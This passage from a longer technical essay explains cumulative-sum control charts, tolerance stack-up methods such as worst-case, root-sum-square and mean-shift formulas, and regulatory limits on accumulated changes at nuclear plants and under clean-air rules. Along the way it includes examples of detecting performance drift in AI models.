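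Run rules, such as signalling after seven consecutive points on one side of the centre line, make a Shewhart chart more sensitive but also cause more false alarms. An unchanged process produces such a run by chance about every 127 readings (2⁷ − 1). Adding that rate to the one false alarm in 370 readings from the ordinary limits leaves about 95 readings between false alarms. On its own, the rule detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 15 readings. The cumulative-sum chart takes 10.4 readings, with 465 readings between false alarms compared with the rule's 127.

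Users usually apply several run rules together, and because the rules overlap, adding their individual alarm rates gives only a rough total. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) shows how to calculate exact figures from the probabilities of moving between patterns of recent points.

A combined scheme adds a limit on single readings to the cumulative sum, so it can catch both small and large shifts. The extra limit should be wider than Shewhart's. Adding limits at three standard deviations to the cumulative-sum chart in the table would cut the time between false alarms from 465 readings to roughly 206. Limits at four standard deviations would cut it only to about 452 and still catch 84% of shifts of five standard deviations at the first reading. Lucas and Saccucci recommended limits of 4 to 4.5 standard deviations for the equivalent EWMA scheme.

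The drawback is that one wild reading, perhaps a recording mistake, can then set off an alarm. For processes prone to outliers, Lucas and Saccucci described a rule that excludes from the average a single reading beyond four standard deviations, but raises an alarm if the next reading is also that far out. They advised against using the rule routinely, because outliers are themselves a sign of trouble.

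### What the optimality results promise

Two theorems support the claim that the cumulative-sum chart is the best possible one, in a specific sense. Both concern a sudden change from one known distribution to another, in independent readings. Gary Lorden proposed the criterion in 1971. Let T be the reading at which the alarm comes, ν the first reading after the change and γ the required average time between false alarms. The aim is to

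minimise the largest value, over every ν and every possible set of earlier readings, of the average of T − ν + 1

subject to: average T without a change ≥ γ

Lorden's criterion measures a chart by its average delay in detecting a change that comes at the worst moment, after the least helpful earlier readings. The average covers only cases in which the chart raised no alarm before the change.

Lorden proved that as γ grows, this worst-case delay grows at least as fast as ln γ/(δ²/2) under any rule, and that the cumulative-sum chart with k = δ/2 achieves that rate. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the chart has the smallest possible worst-case delay for any required γ, not just in the limit.

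Lorden's formula also implies that doubling the time between false alarms delays detection more for smaller shifts. It adds about 1.4 readings to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, 5.5 for half a standard deviation and 139 for a tenth.

Moustakides's result is that, among all charts with the same average time between false alarms, the cumulative-sum chart has the shortest delay for the chosen shift when each chart is at its worst start. Bourazas summarizes this as the shortest ARL, which is too strong if the ARL counts from a fresh start. With an average of 465 readings between false alarms, Lucas and Saccucci's EWMA takes an average of 10.1 readings from its normal start to detect a shift of one standard deviation, slightly fewer than the cumulative-sum chart's 10.4. From its worst start the EWMA takes 13.3, while the upper cumulative sum's worst start is zero, where it normally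 begins. These charts are two-sided and the theorem covers a change in a known direction, so the figures illustrate the result but don't test it.

### When the change is gradual

The theorems don't cover a ramp, in which the average moves a little further with every reading. Ignoring noise, suppose the average climbs by 0.1 standard deviations per reading. With k = 0.5, the upper sum stays at zero for five readings, then gains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. It passes the threshold of 5 at reading 15, when the process has moved 1.5 standard deviations. If the average climbs by only 0.01 per reading, the alarm comes at reading 82, after a movement of 0.82. For a climb of r per reading, the wait is roughly

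k/r + √(2h/r)

The first term is the time the process takes to drift past the allowance, and the second is the time the sum then takes to reach the threshold. A slower ramp takes longer to detect, but the process has moved less by then. Noise often triggers the alarm earlier on a slow ramp, because the sum has many chances to cross the threshold while the shift is still small.

Shewhart's chart does better against a ramp than against a small fixed shift, because the process eventually reaches the chart's limits. With a ramp of 0.1 per reading, the chart has slightly more than an even chance of raising an alarm by reading 19.

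A ramp also distorts the cumulative-sum chart's estimates of when the change began and how large it is. In the slower example, the sum last equals zero at reading 50, so the estimated start is about 50 readings too late. In the faster example, the process has moved 1.5 standard deviations by the time of the alarm, but the estimate is only 1.05 because it averages the shift over the climb.

### A baseline estimated from too little data

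Every ARL so far is correct only if the user knows the baseline average and standard deviation exactly. In practice the user estimates both from preliminary readings. The average of 25 readings typically misses the true average by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the estimate is too low by that amount, every later reading looks 0.2 standard deviations too high. Siegmund's formula then gives about 190 readings between false alarms instead of 465. With 100 preliminary readings, the typical error is 0.1 standard deviations, and the interval is about 350 readings.

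Misestimating the spread causes similar problems. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulated 10,000 estimates of the standard deviation by the usual method and found that a tenth of them were more than 10% too low. An estimate 10% too low makes every standardised reading 11% larger, which cuts the time between false alarms to about 195 readings. An estimate that is too high makes false alarms less frequent but real shifts harder to detect.

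One remedy is to widen the limits to allow for the uncertainty. Axel Gandy and Jan Terje Kvaløy's method repeatedly simulates new preliminary data based on the original set to measure how far off the estimates could be. It then sets limits that would give at least the desired time between false alarms in 90% of cases.

The chapter tries this method on 100 simulated readings with a true average of 50 and a true standard deviation of 5. The estimates are 49.5 and 4.5, and the method raises an EWMA chart's L from 2.938 to 3.384. The chart then detects a simulated shift of one standard deviation at the ninth reading. One series isn't enough to measure how much the higher L delays detection on average, but the chapter reports that Gandy and Kvaløy found the added delay to be slight.

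Franck and colleagues found little or no discussion of process variation in machine-learning work on these charts. Without a standard deviation to scale them, k and h don't determine a known false-alarm rate.

In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), Darabi, Jalali and colleagues tested a cumulative-sum rule in simulations of AI models that help a radio receiver estimate how its surroundings distort a signal. When they set the threshold from 100 periods of normal operation, the rule met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases. Allowing for unusually large errors raised that to 128, and also using 200 periods raised it to all 135.

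### Correlated readings and changes in spread

Darabi and colleagues caution that their guarantees also require independent periods, which a receiver serving the same moving device would not have. If one high reading tends to bring another, the result looks like a shift. In an example from Bourazas, the nominal interval between false alarms is 200 readings, but the actual interval is 38 when each reading carries over 50% of the previous one's deviation. With a carry-over of −0.5, a high reading tends to bring a low one, so the interval rises to 743 and the chart raises alarms too rarely.

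The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and chart the prediction errors, which are roughly independent while the process is unchanged. This restores the false-alarm rate but makes shifts harder to detect, since the predictions soon adapt to the new level. With a carry-over of one half, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a lasting shift of only about 0.58 standard deviations in the prediction errors. By Siegmund's formula, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about 28 readings to detect this shift instead of 10.

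A change in spread can also look like a change in the average. In another of Bourazas's examples, with the same nominal 200 readings, the standard deviation doubles while the average stays the same, and the upper sum raises an alarm after about 15 readings. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends a second cumulative-sum chart for the spread, which tracks the square root of each deviation's size. It detects a 50% increase in the standard deviation in about 19 readings, compared with 103 for a Shewhart chart of the same quantity. Comparing the two cumulative-sum charts helps show whether the average or the spread has changed.

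### A baseline already in decline

Collecting more preliminary data doesn't help if the process is already getting worse during collection. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, encountered this problem in long conversations between a user and a language model. Each conversation had 100 turns, in which the user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse and asked a question with one exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations, 12 with questions of constant difficulty and 18 with difficulty that changed on a schedule.

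When given the full conversation, the models got about 60% of the answers right over the first five turns, but only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy collapsed even in the steady conversations, where the questions stayed easy and which were meant to show normal behaviour and set the false-alarm rate. When the charts tracked accuracy, most versions of the test had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm target.

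For comparison, Şenol also ran each conversation with a correct summary of the current state in place of the history, which removed the early collapse. In the steady easy conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.82 to 0.86, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history. The scheduled change in difficulty was then the only change left for a chart to detect.

Even so, a cumulative-sum rule developed on GPT-4o-mini did badly on the other two models. Within 33 turns of a change, it caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. Early decline can't explain these misses, because the summaries had removed it. The misses were partly due to the rule's design, which averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages. The rule therefore couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34.

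Şenol later tried a rule without that delay, which compared each turn directly with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30. It caught 13 of 18 drifting conversations with GPT-4o-mini, 14 with Llama and 15 with Gemma. Şenol set the thresholds on GPT-4o-mini, where the rule raised no false alarms in 12 steady conversations, but it raised 3 in 12 with Llama, far above the 5% target. Şenol designed this check after seeing the first results, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. The rule also would not solve the original problem, because with the full history most of the collapse happens within the first 30 turns.

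Accuracy is also hard to chart in ordinary use, because nobody has the correct answers to check against. Şenol tried substitutes that need no answer key, but they worked poorly. In GPT-4o-mini's full-history conversations, accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 while the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was settling into wrong answers, so a chart designed to detect less stable replies would not have raised an alarm. With the summaries, the fixed-baseline rule applied to logical coherence caught only 5, 5 and 8 of the 18 drifting conversations, usually later than the accuracy chart did.

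A single conversation also holds too little data. Şenol derives a bound on the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability. For a test that compares average accuracy with a threshold, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is

(1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁) / √n

Here n is the number of answers in the average, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the change, each equal to √(p(1 − p)) for accuracy p. With 20 answers and a starting accuracy of 0.8, the minimum drop is 0.24, so accuracy would have to fall to 0.56. Averaging six conversations at the same turn lowers the minimum drop to 0.10. The formula applies to a single check of the data. Checking at each of the 67 turns from 34 to 100 raises the minimum drop for a single conversation to 0.38.

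In simulations of the actual rules, accuracy had to drop by about 0.5 for a single conversation to give an 80% chance of detection, but the scheduled changes lowered it by only 0.1 to 0.3. When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, a cumulative-sum rule on accuracy caught all three kinds of scheduled change with both Llama and Gemma. Pooling left only two steady groups per model to test for false alarms. The rule raised an alarm in one of Gemma's groups and in neither of Llama's, but even no alarms in two groups is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

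## How tolerance stack-up bounds a total deviation

Designers have to decide whether parts will fit together before they are made. They have no measurements to chart, so they use tolerance stack-up analysis instead. *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods* (Scholz, 1995), written for the aircraft maker Boeing, reviews the main methods, which differ mainly in how much they assume deviations will cancel out. For an assembly of forty similar parts, the most cautious method gives a limit on the total deviation more than six times as wide as the most optimistic one.

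### The assembly as a weighted sum

All of them start from a formula for the dimension that matters, such as a gap:

assembly dimension = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

Here X₁ to Xₙ are the sizes of the parts and a₀ is a constant. Each part's weight a is a sensitivity, the change in the assembly dimension when that part's size increases by one unit and the others stay the same.

In many assemblies every weight is +1 or −1. Chase, in *Minimum-Cost Tolerance Allocation*, gives the example of a shaft that turns in a housing, with a gap at one end that should be 0.020 ± 0.015 inches. Seven part sizes determine the gap. Three widen it as they increase and four narrow it, so the gap is the sum of the three minus the sum of the four.

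The weights in a one-way clutch, such as the one in a lawn-mower starter, depend on its geometry. Rollers jam between a hub and a ring, and the clutch works properly only if the angle of contact stays within 1 degree of the intended 7. By Chase's figures, an extra thousandth of an inch on a roller's radius changes the angle by about 0.60 degrees. The same change in the size of the hub or the ring shifts it by only about 0.15 degrees, so the rollers need much tighter tolerances.

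The clutch angle isn't exactly proportional to the sizes, but a straight line is close enough for small deviations. The weights are the slopes of that line. A designer finds them by taking the partial derivatives of the assembly dimension at the intended sizes.

### Worst-case stacking

The assembly dimension is largest when every part with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every part with a negative weight is at its lower limit. It is smallest when the parts are at the opposite limits. If part i may differ from its intended size by up to Tᵢ in either direction, the most that the assembly can be off is

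worst case = |a₁|T₁ + |a₂|T₂ + … + |aₙ|Tₙ

The absolute-value bars remove the minus signs, because a part that narrows the gap can do as much harm as one that widens it. In the clutch, the hub's tolerance contributes 0.61 degrees, the rollers' 0.24 and the ring's 0.12, for a total of 0.97 degrees, just inside the limit of 1 degree. The shaft's original tolerances add up to 0.0245 inches, well over the permitted 0.015.

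This method is attractive because it guarantees that every assembly will fit, whatever the pattern of deviations, if every part is within its tolerance and the worst case is within the limit. That guarantee requires checking every part, although a simple pass-or-fail gauge is enough.

The drawback is that the total grows in proportion to the number of parts. If all weights are ±1 and all tolerances are T, the worst case for n parts is nT. In Scholz's example, an assembly may be off by at most 0.004 inches. Each part's tolerance can then be only 0.0004 inches with ten parts and 0.0001 with forty, which may be very expensive to achieve. Scholz adds that a true worst case should be extremely rare unless someone deliberately picks the worst parts.

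### Root-sum-square stacking

Root-sum-square stacking uses the fact that deviations partly cancel, but it allows a few assemblies to fail. Its basic form assumes that each part's deviations centre on zero, are independent of the other parts' deviations, and follow a normal distribution. It also assumes that the tolerance equals three standard deviations, so 99.73% of parts are within it.

When deviations are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add:

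σ² of the assembly = a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂² + … + aₙ²σₙ²

Each σᵢ is Tᵢ/3. Substituting that and taking three standard deviations of the assembly as its limit gives

root-sum-square = √(a₁²T₁² + a₂²T₂² + … + aₙ²Tₙ²)

and 99.73% of assemblies are within that limit. For the clutch it is 0.66 degrees instead of 0.97, and for the shaft 0.0111 inches instead of 0.0245. The original shaft tolerances fail the worst-case test but pass this one.

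With equal tolerances and weights of ±1, the total is T√n. To see where the square root comes from, suppose two parts are each off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their total is equally likely to be +2, 0, 0 or −2. The squares are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2, so the standard deviation of the total is √2. Each further part is as likely to reduce the total as to increase it, so it adds 1 to the average square. The standard deviation for n parts is therefore √n. If every part is off by +1 instead, nothing cancels and the total is n.

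Scholz compares the two methods to two ways of getting from one corner of a rectangular box to the opposite corner. The worst case is the distance along the edges, and the root-sum-square is the length of the diagonal, by Pythagoras's theorem. If each part has a tolerance of T = 1, ten parts have a worst case of 10 and a root-sum-square of 3.16. With forty parts, the worst case rises to 40, but the root-sum-square only doubles, to 6.32.

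The same arithmetic applies to successive steps. The owner in the opening example allowed ten adjustments of up to 3 units each, for which the root-sum-square is 9.5 units. Each adjustment used only a third of its tolerance, yet the process moved 10 units. If the adjustments were independent, the total would exceed the root-sum-square limit about once in 370 cases, but ten adjustments in the same direction are not independent.

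### When the assumptions fail

The normal distribution is the least troublesome assumption. The total of many independent deviations is close to normal even if the individual deviations are not, as long as a few parts don't dominate it. But if a part is equally likely to be anywhere within its tolerance T, its standard deviation is T/√3 rather than T/3, so the root-sum-square has to be multiplied by √3, about 1.73. Ten such parts with equal tolerances have a limit of 5.48T instead of 3.16T. Scholz also cautions that the normal approximation is weakest in the extremes, where a calculated 99.73% might really be 98%. That would mean about seven times as many failures.

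Independence matters more. Scholz calls it probably the most essential foundation of the method, and says it commonly fails because several parts in the assembly come from the same process or because heat expands them all together.

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a standard guide to measurement uncertainty, gives an example in which a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor and then connects the ten in series. The reference's value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms. The uncertainty for the chain is 1 ohm, because any error in the reference is present in all ten resistors with the same sign. Root-sum-square stacking gives only 0.32 ohms.

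Even weak dependence can do damage if there are many parts. Suppose that every pair of deviations has a correlation r, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. For equal tolerances and weights of +1, the limit becomes

T√(n + n(n − 1)r)

With T = 1 and r = 0.1, ten parts have a limit of 4.36 instead of 3.16. Forty parts have a limit of 14 instead of 6.32, because they form 780 pairs and each pair contributes a little.

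The remaining assumption, that every process centres exactly on its intended size, is hardly ever true. Wevolver's *Tolerance stack up analysis* (2026), a guide for practising engineers, still attributes optimistic root-sum-square results to violated assumptions of this kind.

### Allowing for mean shifts

A mean shift is the persistent part of a deviation. It may come from tool wear or from an operator's inability to centre the machine exactly. Some shifts are deliberate. A machinist who would rather rework a part than scrap it leaves extra material on, since removing metal is easier than adding it. If one machinist drills holes slightly too small for this reason and another makes the fasteners slightly too thick, both shifts reduce the clearance between the holes and the fasteners.

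Random scatter differs from one assembly to the next, but a mean shift is the same in all of them. A method that Mansoor proposed in 1963, and that Greenwood and Chase developed further in 1987, handles the two separately. It lets up to a fraction η of each tolerance be mean shift, and requires the scatter to fit into the rest:

mean shift ≤ ηT

three standard deviations of scatter ≤ (1 − η)T

The shifts may all act in the same direction, so the method adds them as in the worst case, which gives nηT. The scatter is independent from part to part, so its total is √n(1 − η)T. Adding the two gives

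total = nηT + √n(1 − η)T = nT(η + (1 − η)/√n)

For unequal parts, the total is η times the worst case plus (1 − η) times the root-sum-square, so it ranges from root-sum-square stacking at η = 0 to worst-case stacking at η = 1.

With T = 1 and η = 0.2, ten parts have shifts that add up to at most 10 × 0.2 = 2 and scatter of up to 3.16 × 0.8 = 2.53, for a total of 4.53. With forty parts, the shifts can reach 8 and the scatter 5.06, for a total of 13.06. The shifts make up 44% of the total for ten parts and 61% for forty. They equal the scatter at sixteen parts and exceed it beyond that, even though each shift is at most a fifth of its part's tolerance.

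The formula gives a slightly larger total than necessary. When a large shift has moved the assemblies towards one limit, almost none fail at the other, so about 0.135% fail instead of 0.27%. Scholz shows that reducing the scatter term by 7.3% restores the original failure rate, but this lowers the total for forty parts only from 13.06 to 12.69.

### Bender's factor of 1.5

As a simpler correction, many engineers have multiplied the root-sum-square by a fixed number. In 1962 Arthur Bender suggested 1.5. According to Scholz, Bender chose this number to offset the optimism of production operators, who usually give about two thirds of the true spread when asked what tolerance they can hold.

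The table compares this factor with the other methods for parts with T = 1 and weights of ±1.

| Parts | Worst case | Root-sum-square | Bender (× 1.5) | Mean-shift formula (η = 0.2) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.16 | 4.74 | 4.53 |
| 13 | 13 | 3.61 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 9.49 | 13.06 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 28.00 |

Bender's factor covers the mean shifts of ten parts with a little to spare, but from thirteen parts on it is too small. The two limits are equal when

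η√n + (1 − η) = 1.5, or √n = (0.5 + η)/η

For η = 0.2 this gives √n = 3.5 and n = 12.25. With η = 0.1 the factor is large enough for up to 36 parts, and with η = 0.05 for up to 121. A larger factor would only raise these limits, because a term proportional to n eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

If all forty shifts are at their limit in the same direction, they move the average assembly by 8, which is beyond the root-sum-square limit of 6.32. About 84% of assemblies would then be outside that limit, and about 19% would be outside Bender's. For ten parts, the figures are 8% and less than 0.1%, so an engineer who had used Bender's factor successfully on small assemblies would have had no warning of the problem in large ones.

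Very precise parts don't solve this either. In *Design for Tolerance of Electro-Mechanical Assemblies*, Narahari, Sudarsan and colleagues (1998) describe Motorola's Six Sigma programme, which requires each part's tolerance to be at least six standard deviations and allows for a mean shift of 1.5 standard deviations, a figure they trace to Bender's work. Even with that shift, only 3.4 parts per million are outside their tolerance, but the shift is still a quarter of the tolerance. In forty such parts with T = 1, shifts in one direction could add up to 10, and the scatter would bring the total to 13.16.

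One of Motorola's stacking formulas accounts for the shifts by inflating each part's standard deviation. For the same forty parts, it gives a limit of 4.22, less than half the total deviation the shifts alone could produce. The formula treats the shifts as if they varied independently, so its limit is reliable only when the shifts tend to cancel.

### Do the shifts share a direction?

Adding all the shifts at full size may be too pessimistic. If forty machines each miss their target for unrelated reasons, some will be high and others low, and the shifts will partly cancel even though each one persists. In a discussion of Mansoor's paper, a statistician named Desmond suggested root-sum-square stacking for the shifts as well. Mansoor had considered the idea and rejected it as too optimistic.

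Scholz found the source of the optimism. If every part has the same η, Desmond's formula gives

√n(1 − η)T + √nηT = √nT

which is the plain root-sum-square, as if mean shifts cost nothing. The mistake is to shrink the scatter of every part as though its shift were at the limit. Random shifts are mostly smaller than that, which leaves room for more scatter within the tolerance.

Scholz's corrected version leaves the scatter at its full size and treats each shift as equally likely to be anywhere up to its limit:

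total = (1 + 1.73η)√nT

For η = 0.2, the total is 1.346 times the root-sum-square, or 4.26 for ten parts and 8.51 for forty. It grows with √n, so Bender's factor would cover it for any number of parts. Forty parts need a limit of 8.51 if their shifts are unrelated, or 13.06 if they all shift in the same direction. Parts from one machine may well shift in the same direction, and so may AI models from one developer.

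Another problem with the calculation is that a factory sets up its machines and then makes many assemblies with the same mean shifts. If those shifts happen to add up instead of cancelling, a large share of the output, rather than an occasional assembly, could fail until somebody corrects the machines.

In *Statistical tolerancing*, a Boeing patent on aircraft assembly, Atkinson, Miller and Scholz consider it achievable to keep a hole's average position within 10% of the full width of its tolerance band, which corresponds to η = 0.2. For eight parts, they multiply the root-sum-square by 1.307 if the shifts all line up and by 1.183 if they are random. They have no data on which case is closer to the truth, so they average the two factors and round the result to 1.25.

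A typical fuselage calculation has about eight significant tolerances, so the patent recommends a factor of 1.25 for most work up to that number. If all eight shifts lined up at their limits, about 0.5% of assemblies would fail instead of the intended 0.27%, which is an acceptable error. The error would be much larger for forty parts, where the factor for aligned shifts is about 2.0. Atkinson and colleagues add the tolerances of the tools that hold parts in place at full size, because a factory has too few tools to rely on an average.

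They also let a supplier exceed the limit on shifts, up to a point, if it reduces the scatter enough to compensate. The mean-shift formula shows how large that reduction must be when the shifts are all in the same direction. With ten parts, raising η from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the shifts take up one more unit of the 4.53 total, so the scatter would have to fall by about 40% to keep the total unchanged. With forty parts, it would have to fall by about 79%.

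### Why repeated recentring adds variation

An operator who notices that a process is off-centre can reset it, but each new setting will also be slightly off, by a different amount. Over many resets, the shift stops being persistent and becomes part of the scatter. Scholz describes this as physically transforming mean shifts into variability, and offers it as a partial defence of fixed factors such as Bender's, which treat shifts as extra scatter.

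Suppose again that T = 1 and η = 0.2, and that each reset leaves the process equally likely to be anywhere within 0.2 of its target. The scatter at any one setting has a standard deviation of 0.8/3 = 0.267, and the setting itself has one of 0.2/√3 = 0.115. Together they have a standard deviation of

√(0.267² + 0.115²) = 0.291

so each part becomes about 9% more variable over time. But the errors of different parts now cancel to some extent. Over many resets, the limit for forty parts is 3 × 0.291 × √40 = 5.5, compared with 13.06 for persistent shifts in one direction.

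That improvement depends on reset errors that go in both directions and are independent from part to part. An operator who always leaves a little extra material will reproduce the same shift each time. Scholz doubts that recentring is a good strategy, because a shifted process produces rejects mostly at one end of the tolerance, while a more variable one produces them at both. Western Electric found that resetting after every reading is worse still, because most of the adjustments then respond to noise.

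### Dividing a permitted total

Designers usually work backward from the assembly's permitted total deviation to a tolerance for each part. If all n parts get the same tolerance, it is the total divided by n for the worst case, by √n for root-sum-square stacking, or by nη + √n(1 − η) for the mean-shift formula. For a permitted total of 10 and η = 0.2, these tolerances are 1, 3.16 and 2.21 with ten parts, and 0.25, 1.58 and 0.77 with forty.

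Equal tolerances are rarely the cheapest choice, because some parts are easier to make precisely than others. Chase represents the cost of a part as

cost = A + B/Tᵏ

where A is a fixed cost, B sets the cost of precision for that part, and k determines how steeply the cost rises as the tolerance T shrinks. The cheapest division under worst-case stacking is the one at which loosening any part's tolerance by a tiny amount would save the same sum. If the savings differed, the designer could loosen the part with the larger saving, tighten another by the same amount, and come out ahead. That condition makes kB/Tᵏ⁺¹ equal for all parts. Under root-sum-square stacking, a wide tolerance uses up more of the total for each further increase, and the quantity to equalise is kB/Tᵏ⁺².

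In the shaft example, the original tolerances cost $9.34 per assembly but add up to more than the permitted 0.015 inches in the worst case. The cheapest tolerances that meet the worst-case limit cost $11.07. With root-sum-square stacking, the cost is $8.06, or $8.08 after allowing for the 0.27% of assemblies that fail. Each figure includes $4 for setup, so the precision-dependent cost is about 74% higher with the worst-case method than with root-sum-square stacking.

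Three of the seven parts, a retaining ring and two bearings, come from suppliers, and the designer can't change their tolerances. Added at full size, these tolerances use up 0.0065 inches, or 43% of the permitted total, leaving the rest for the other four parts. Under root-sum-square stacking, they use up less than 7% of the permitted sum of squares, because squaring shrinks the share of small deviations.

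The $8.06 design depends on well-centred processes. Its tolerances add up to 0.0353 inches in the worst case, so with η = 0.2 the mean-shift formula gives

0.2 × 0.0353 + 0.8 × 0.0150 = 0.0191 inches

which is 27% over the limit. If all the shifts were as large as allowed and lined up, about 2.3% of assemblies would fail. The original $9.34 tolerances give 0.0138 inches by the same formula and would pass. Most of the apparent saving of $1.28 therefore comes from using up the margin that would have absorbed the shifts.

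Some failures may be worth accepting if they only cost money. Chase calculates that the cheapest design for the shaft would reject 4.2% of assemblies, and each good one would cost $7.67. When setup costs are twice as high, each rejected assembly wastes more money, and the cheapest rejection rate falls to 2.4%. This reasoning doesn't apply to an assembly whose failure could injure someone.

The cost figures are also uncertain. Chase says little work has been done to verify the shape of the cost curves, and the underlying study of machining costs is decades old. The method can recommend tolerances looser than a machine would ever produce. When Chase scaled up the clutch's hub and ring tolerances to use the whole permitted angle under root-sum-square stacking, both went beyond the normal range of the chosen processes. Armillotta (2024) reports in *Estimation of cost reduction by tolerance optimization*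 that designers often use simple rules instead, such as equal tolerances or tolerances proportional to size. One possible reason is that they can't easily predict how much optimising would save.

Each method also requires different inspections. The worst-case guarantee requires the factory to check every part. With root-sum-square stacking, inspectors can measure samples instead, but precisely enough to show that the process is stable. If the calculation allows for mean shifts, the factory must also keep each shift within its limit. In the Boeing patent, inspectors estimate the shift and scatter of each batch from a sample, and measure every part if the batch fails. A cumulative-sum chart of the batch averages can also help them detect small, persistent shifts.

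### When deviations don't simply add

All these formulas treat the total as a weighted sum, which fails when the effect of one deviation depends on another. Suppose the assembly dimension is off by X₁ × X₂, where both intended values are zero. Changing either one alone has no effect, so both sensitivities are zero and the formulas give a total deviation of zero. But if both are off by 1, the assembly is off by 1. Testing each change separately would not reveal this error either.

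Scholz gives a case from aircraft work, the distance between the centre of a hole and its intended position. If the hole is off by X₁ sideways and X₂ vertically, the distance is

√(X₁² + X₂²)

An error in any direction increases this distance, so a deviation to the left can't offset an upward one. The graph of the distance is a cone with its tip at zero, where no flat surface approximates it. If each deviation is normal with a tolerance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1/3, each one exceeds 1 in 0.27% of cases, but the distance exceeds 1 in 1.1%.

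For smooth but strongly curved relationships, designers can add further terms to the straight-line approximation. Narahari and colleagues also describe a numerical method that, for an assembly of n parts, evaluates 2n² + 1 chosen combinations of part sizes, or 201 for ten parts. The most widely used alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random size for each part and calculates the assembly dimension. The share of simulated assemblies outside the limit estimates the failure rate.

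Simulation can handle almost any relationship, but it needs many runs to measure a rare failure. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Estimating a failure rate of 0.27% with a standard error one-tenth that size takes about 37,000 runs, which may be impractical if each run requires a long engineering calculation.

A simulation can also be wrong in the same way as the simpler formula. If the programmer draws every deviation independently around the intended size, forty parts with additive effects will appear to stay within 6.32 in 99.73% of runs, as root-sum-square stacking predicts. To represent mean shifts, the programmer has to draw one set of shifts, keep it for a whole production run of simulated assemblies, then repeat with new sets. Parts with a common cause of error also need a common term in their shifts, because independent draws would cancel much of the shift that the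 real parts share.

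## Rules that track the total of many approved changes

The designer of an assembly knows how many parts it has and can divide the permitted total among them in advance. A regulator usually can't, because nobody knows how many changes the owner of a power station will request over several decades. Some regulators instead keep a running total, approving changes one at a time and checking each against how much of the limit earlier changes have already used.

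A rule that tracks the total of many approved changes needs a starting point, a limit on the total and a decision about what resets the total. It may also limit the size of a single step. If the total resets after every approval, the rule limits only individual steps.

### Nuclear power stations

A US nuclear operator that wants to test its valves less often, or to run longer while a backup system is out of service, may need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how to justify such a change with a probabilistic risk assessment. This model lists the chains of failures that could cause an accident and estimates how often each would occur.

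The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core. The guide gives its limits as powers of ten, such as 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, but they are easier to compare as accidents per million years of reactor operation.

| Increase from one change (per million reactor-years) | How the NRC treats the application |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total |
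| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Does not normally consider it |

A change must also meet a second set of limits, each ten times lower, for accidents that would release a large amount of radioactive material before emergency services could protect people nearby.

How much risk an operator may add therefore depends on how much the plant already carries. Five increases of 9 would take a plant from 50 to 95, and soon afterwards it would no longer qualify for increases of that size. The limit is softer for the smallest changes. Fifty-five increases of 0.9 would take the same plant from 50 to 99.5, and each would fall in the most lenient band. The next increase of 0.9 could too, even though it would take the total past 100. The NRC shifts its attention to reducing the risk only when there are signs that the total is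 "considerably higher" than 100.

Tracking is meant to catch this kind of accumulation. The NRC expects an operator's risk model to include the effects of past changes. For changes that the operator has submitted for approval but not yet added to the model, it should report the calculated effect of each on risk, the equipment and procedures affected, and any compensating measures. If an application comes close to the limits, the operator should also report the combined effect of earlier changes and the trend. These records are kept partly because changes can interact in ways that are hard to model, which is also why simple stack-up formulas fail.

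The total here is the plant's present level of risk, not its distance from the original design, so nobody has to preserve the original for comparison, and no approval restarts the count. An improvement that lowers the risk makes room for later increases, but the NRC restricts such trade-offs within a package of changes. An operator should not offset a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. NRC staff also worry that changes affecting a large class of equipment could raise many failure rates together, much as a shared mean shift moves many parts in the same direction.

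These rules are less strict than their numerical limits make them seem. The guide is voluntary, and the NRC describes the lines between the bands as "intentionally blurry". An operator whose change falls in a stricter band can argue that it belongs in a more lenient one, for example because parts of the calculation were deliberately cautious. Operators that approve their own changes under a delegated process can't make this argument and must take any change that exceeds the limits to the NRC. The guide doesn't cover changes that need no NRC approval, so these affect the total only when the operator updates its risk model.

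### Clean air

Since 1977 the US Clean Air Act has set a budget for how far pollution may rise above a starting level in areas where the air is cleaner than national standards require. This budget is called the increment. For sulphur dioxide, the annual-average increment is 2 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and wilderness areas, 20 in most other places, and 40 in areas that a state designates for more industrial growth. The national standards still apply as a ceiling.

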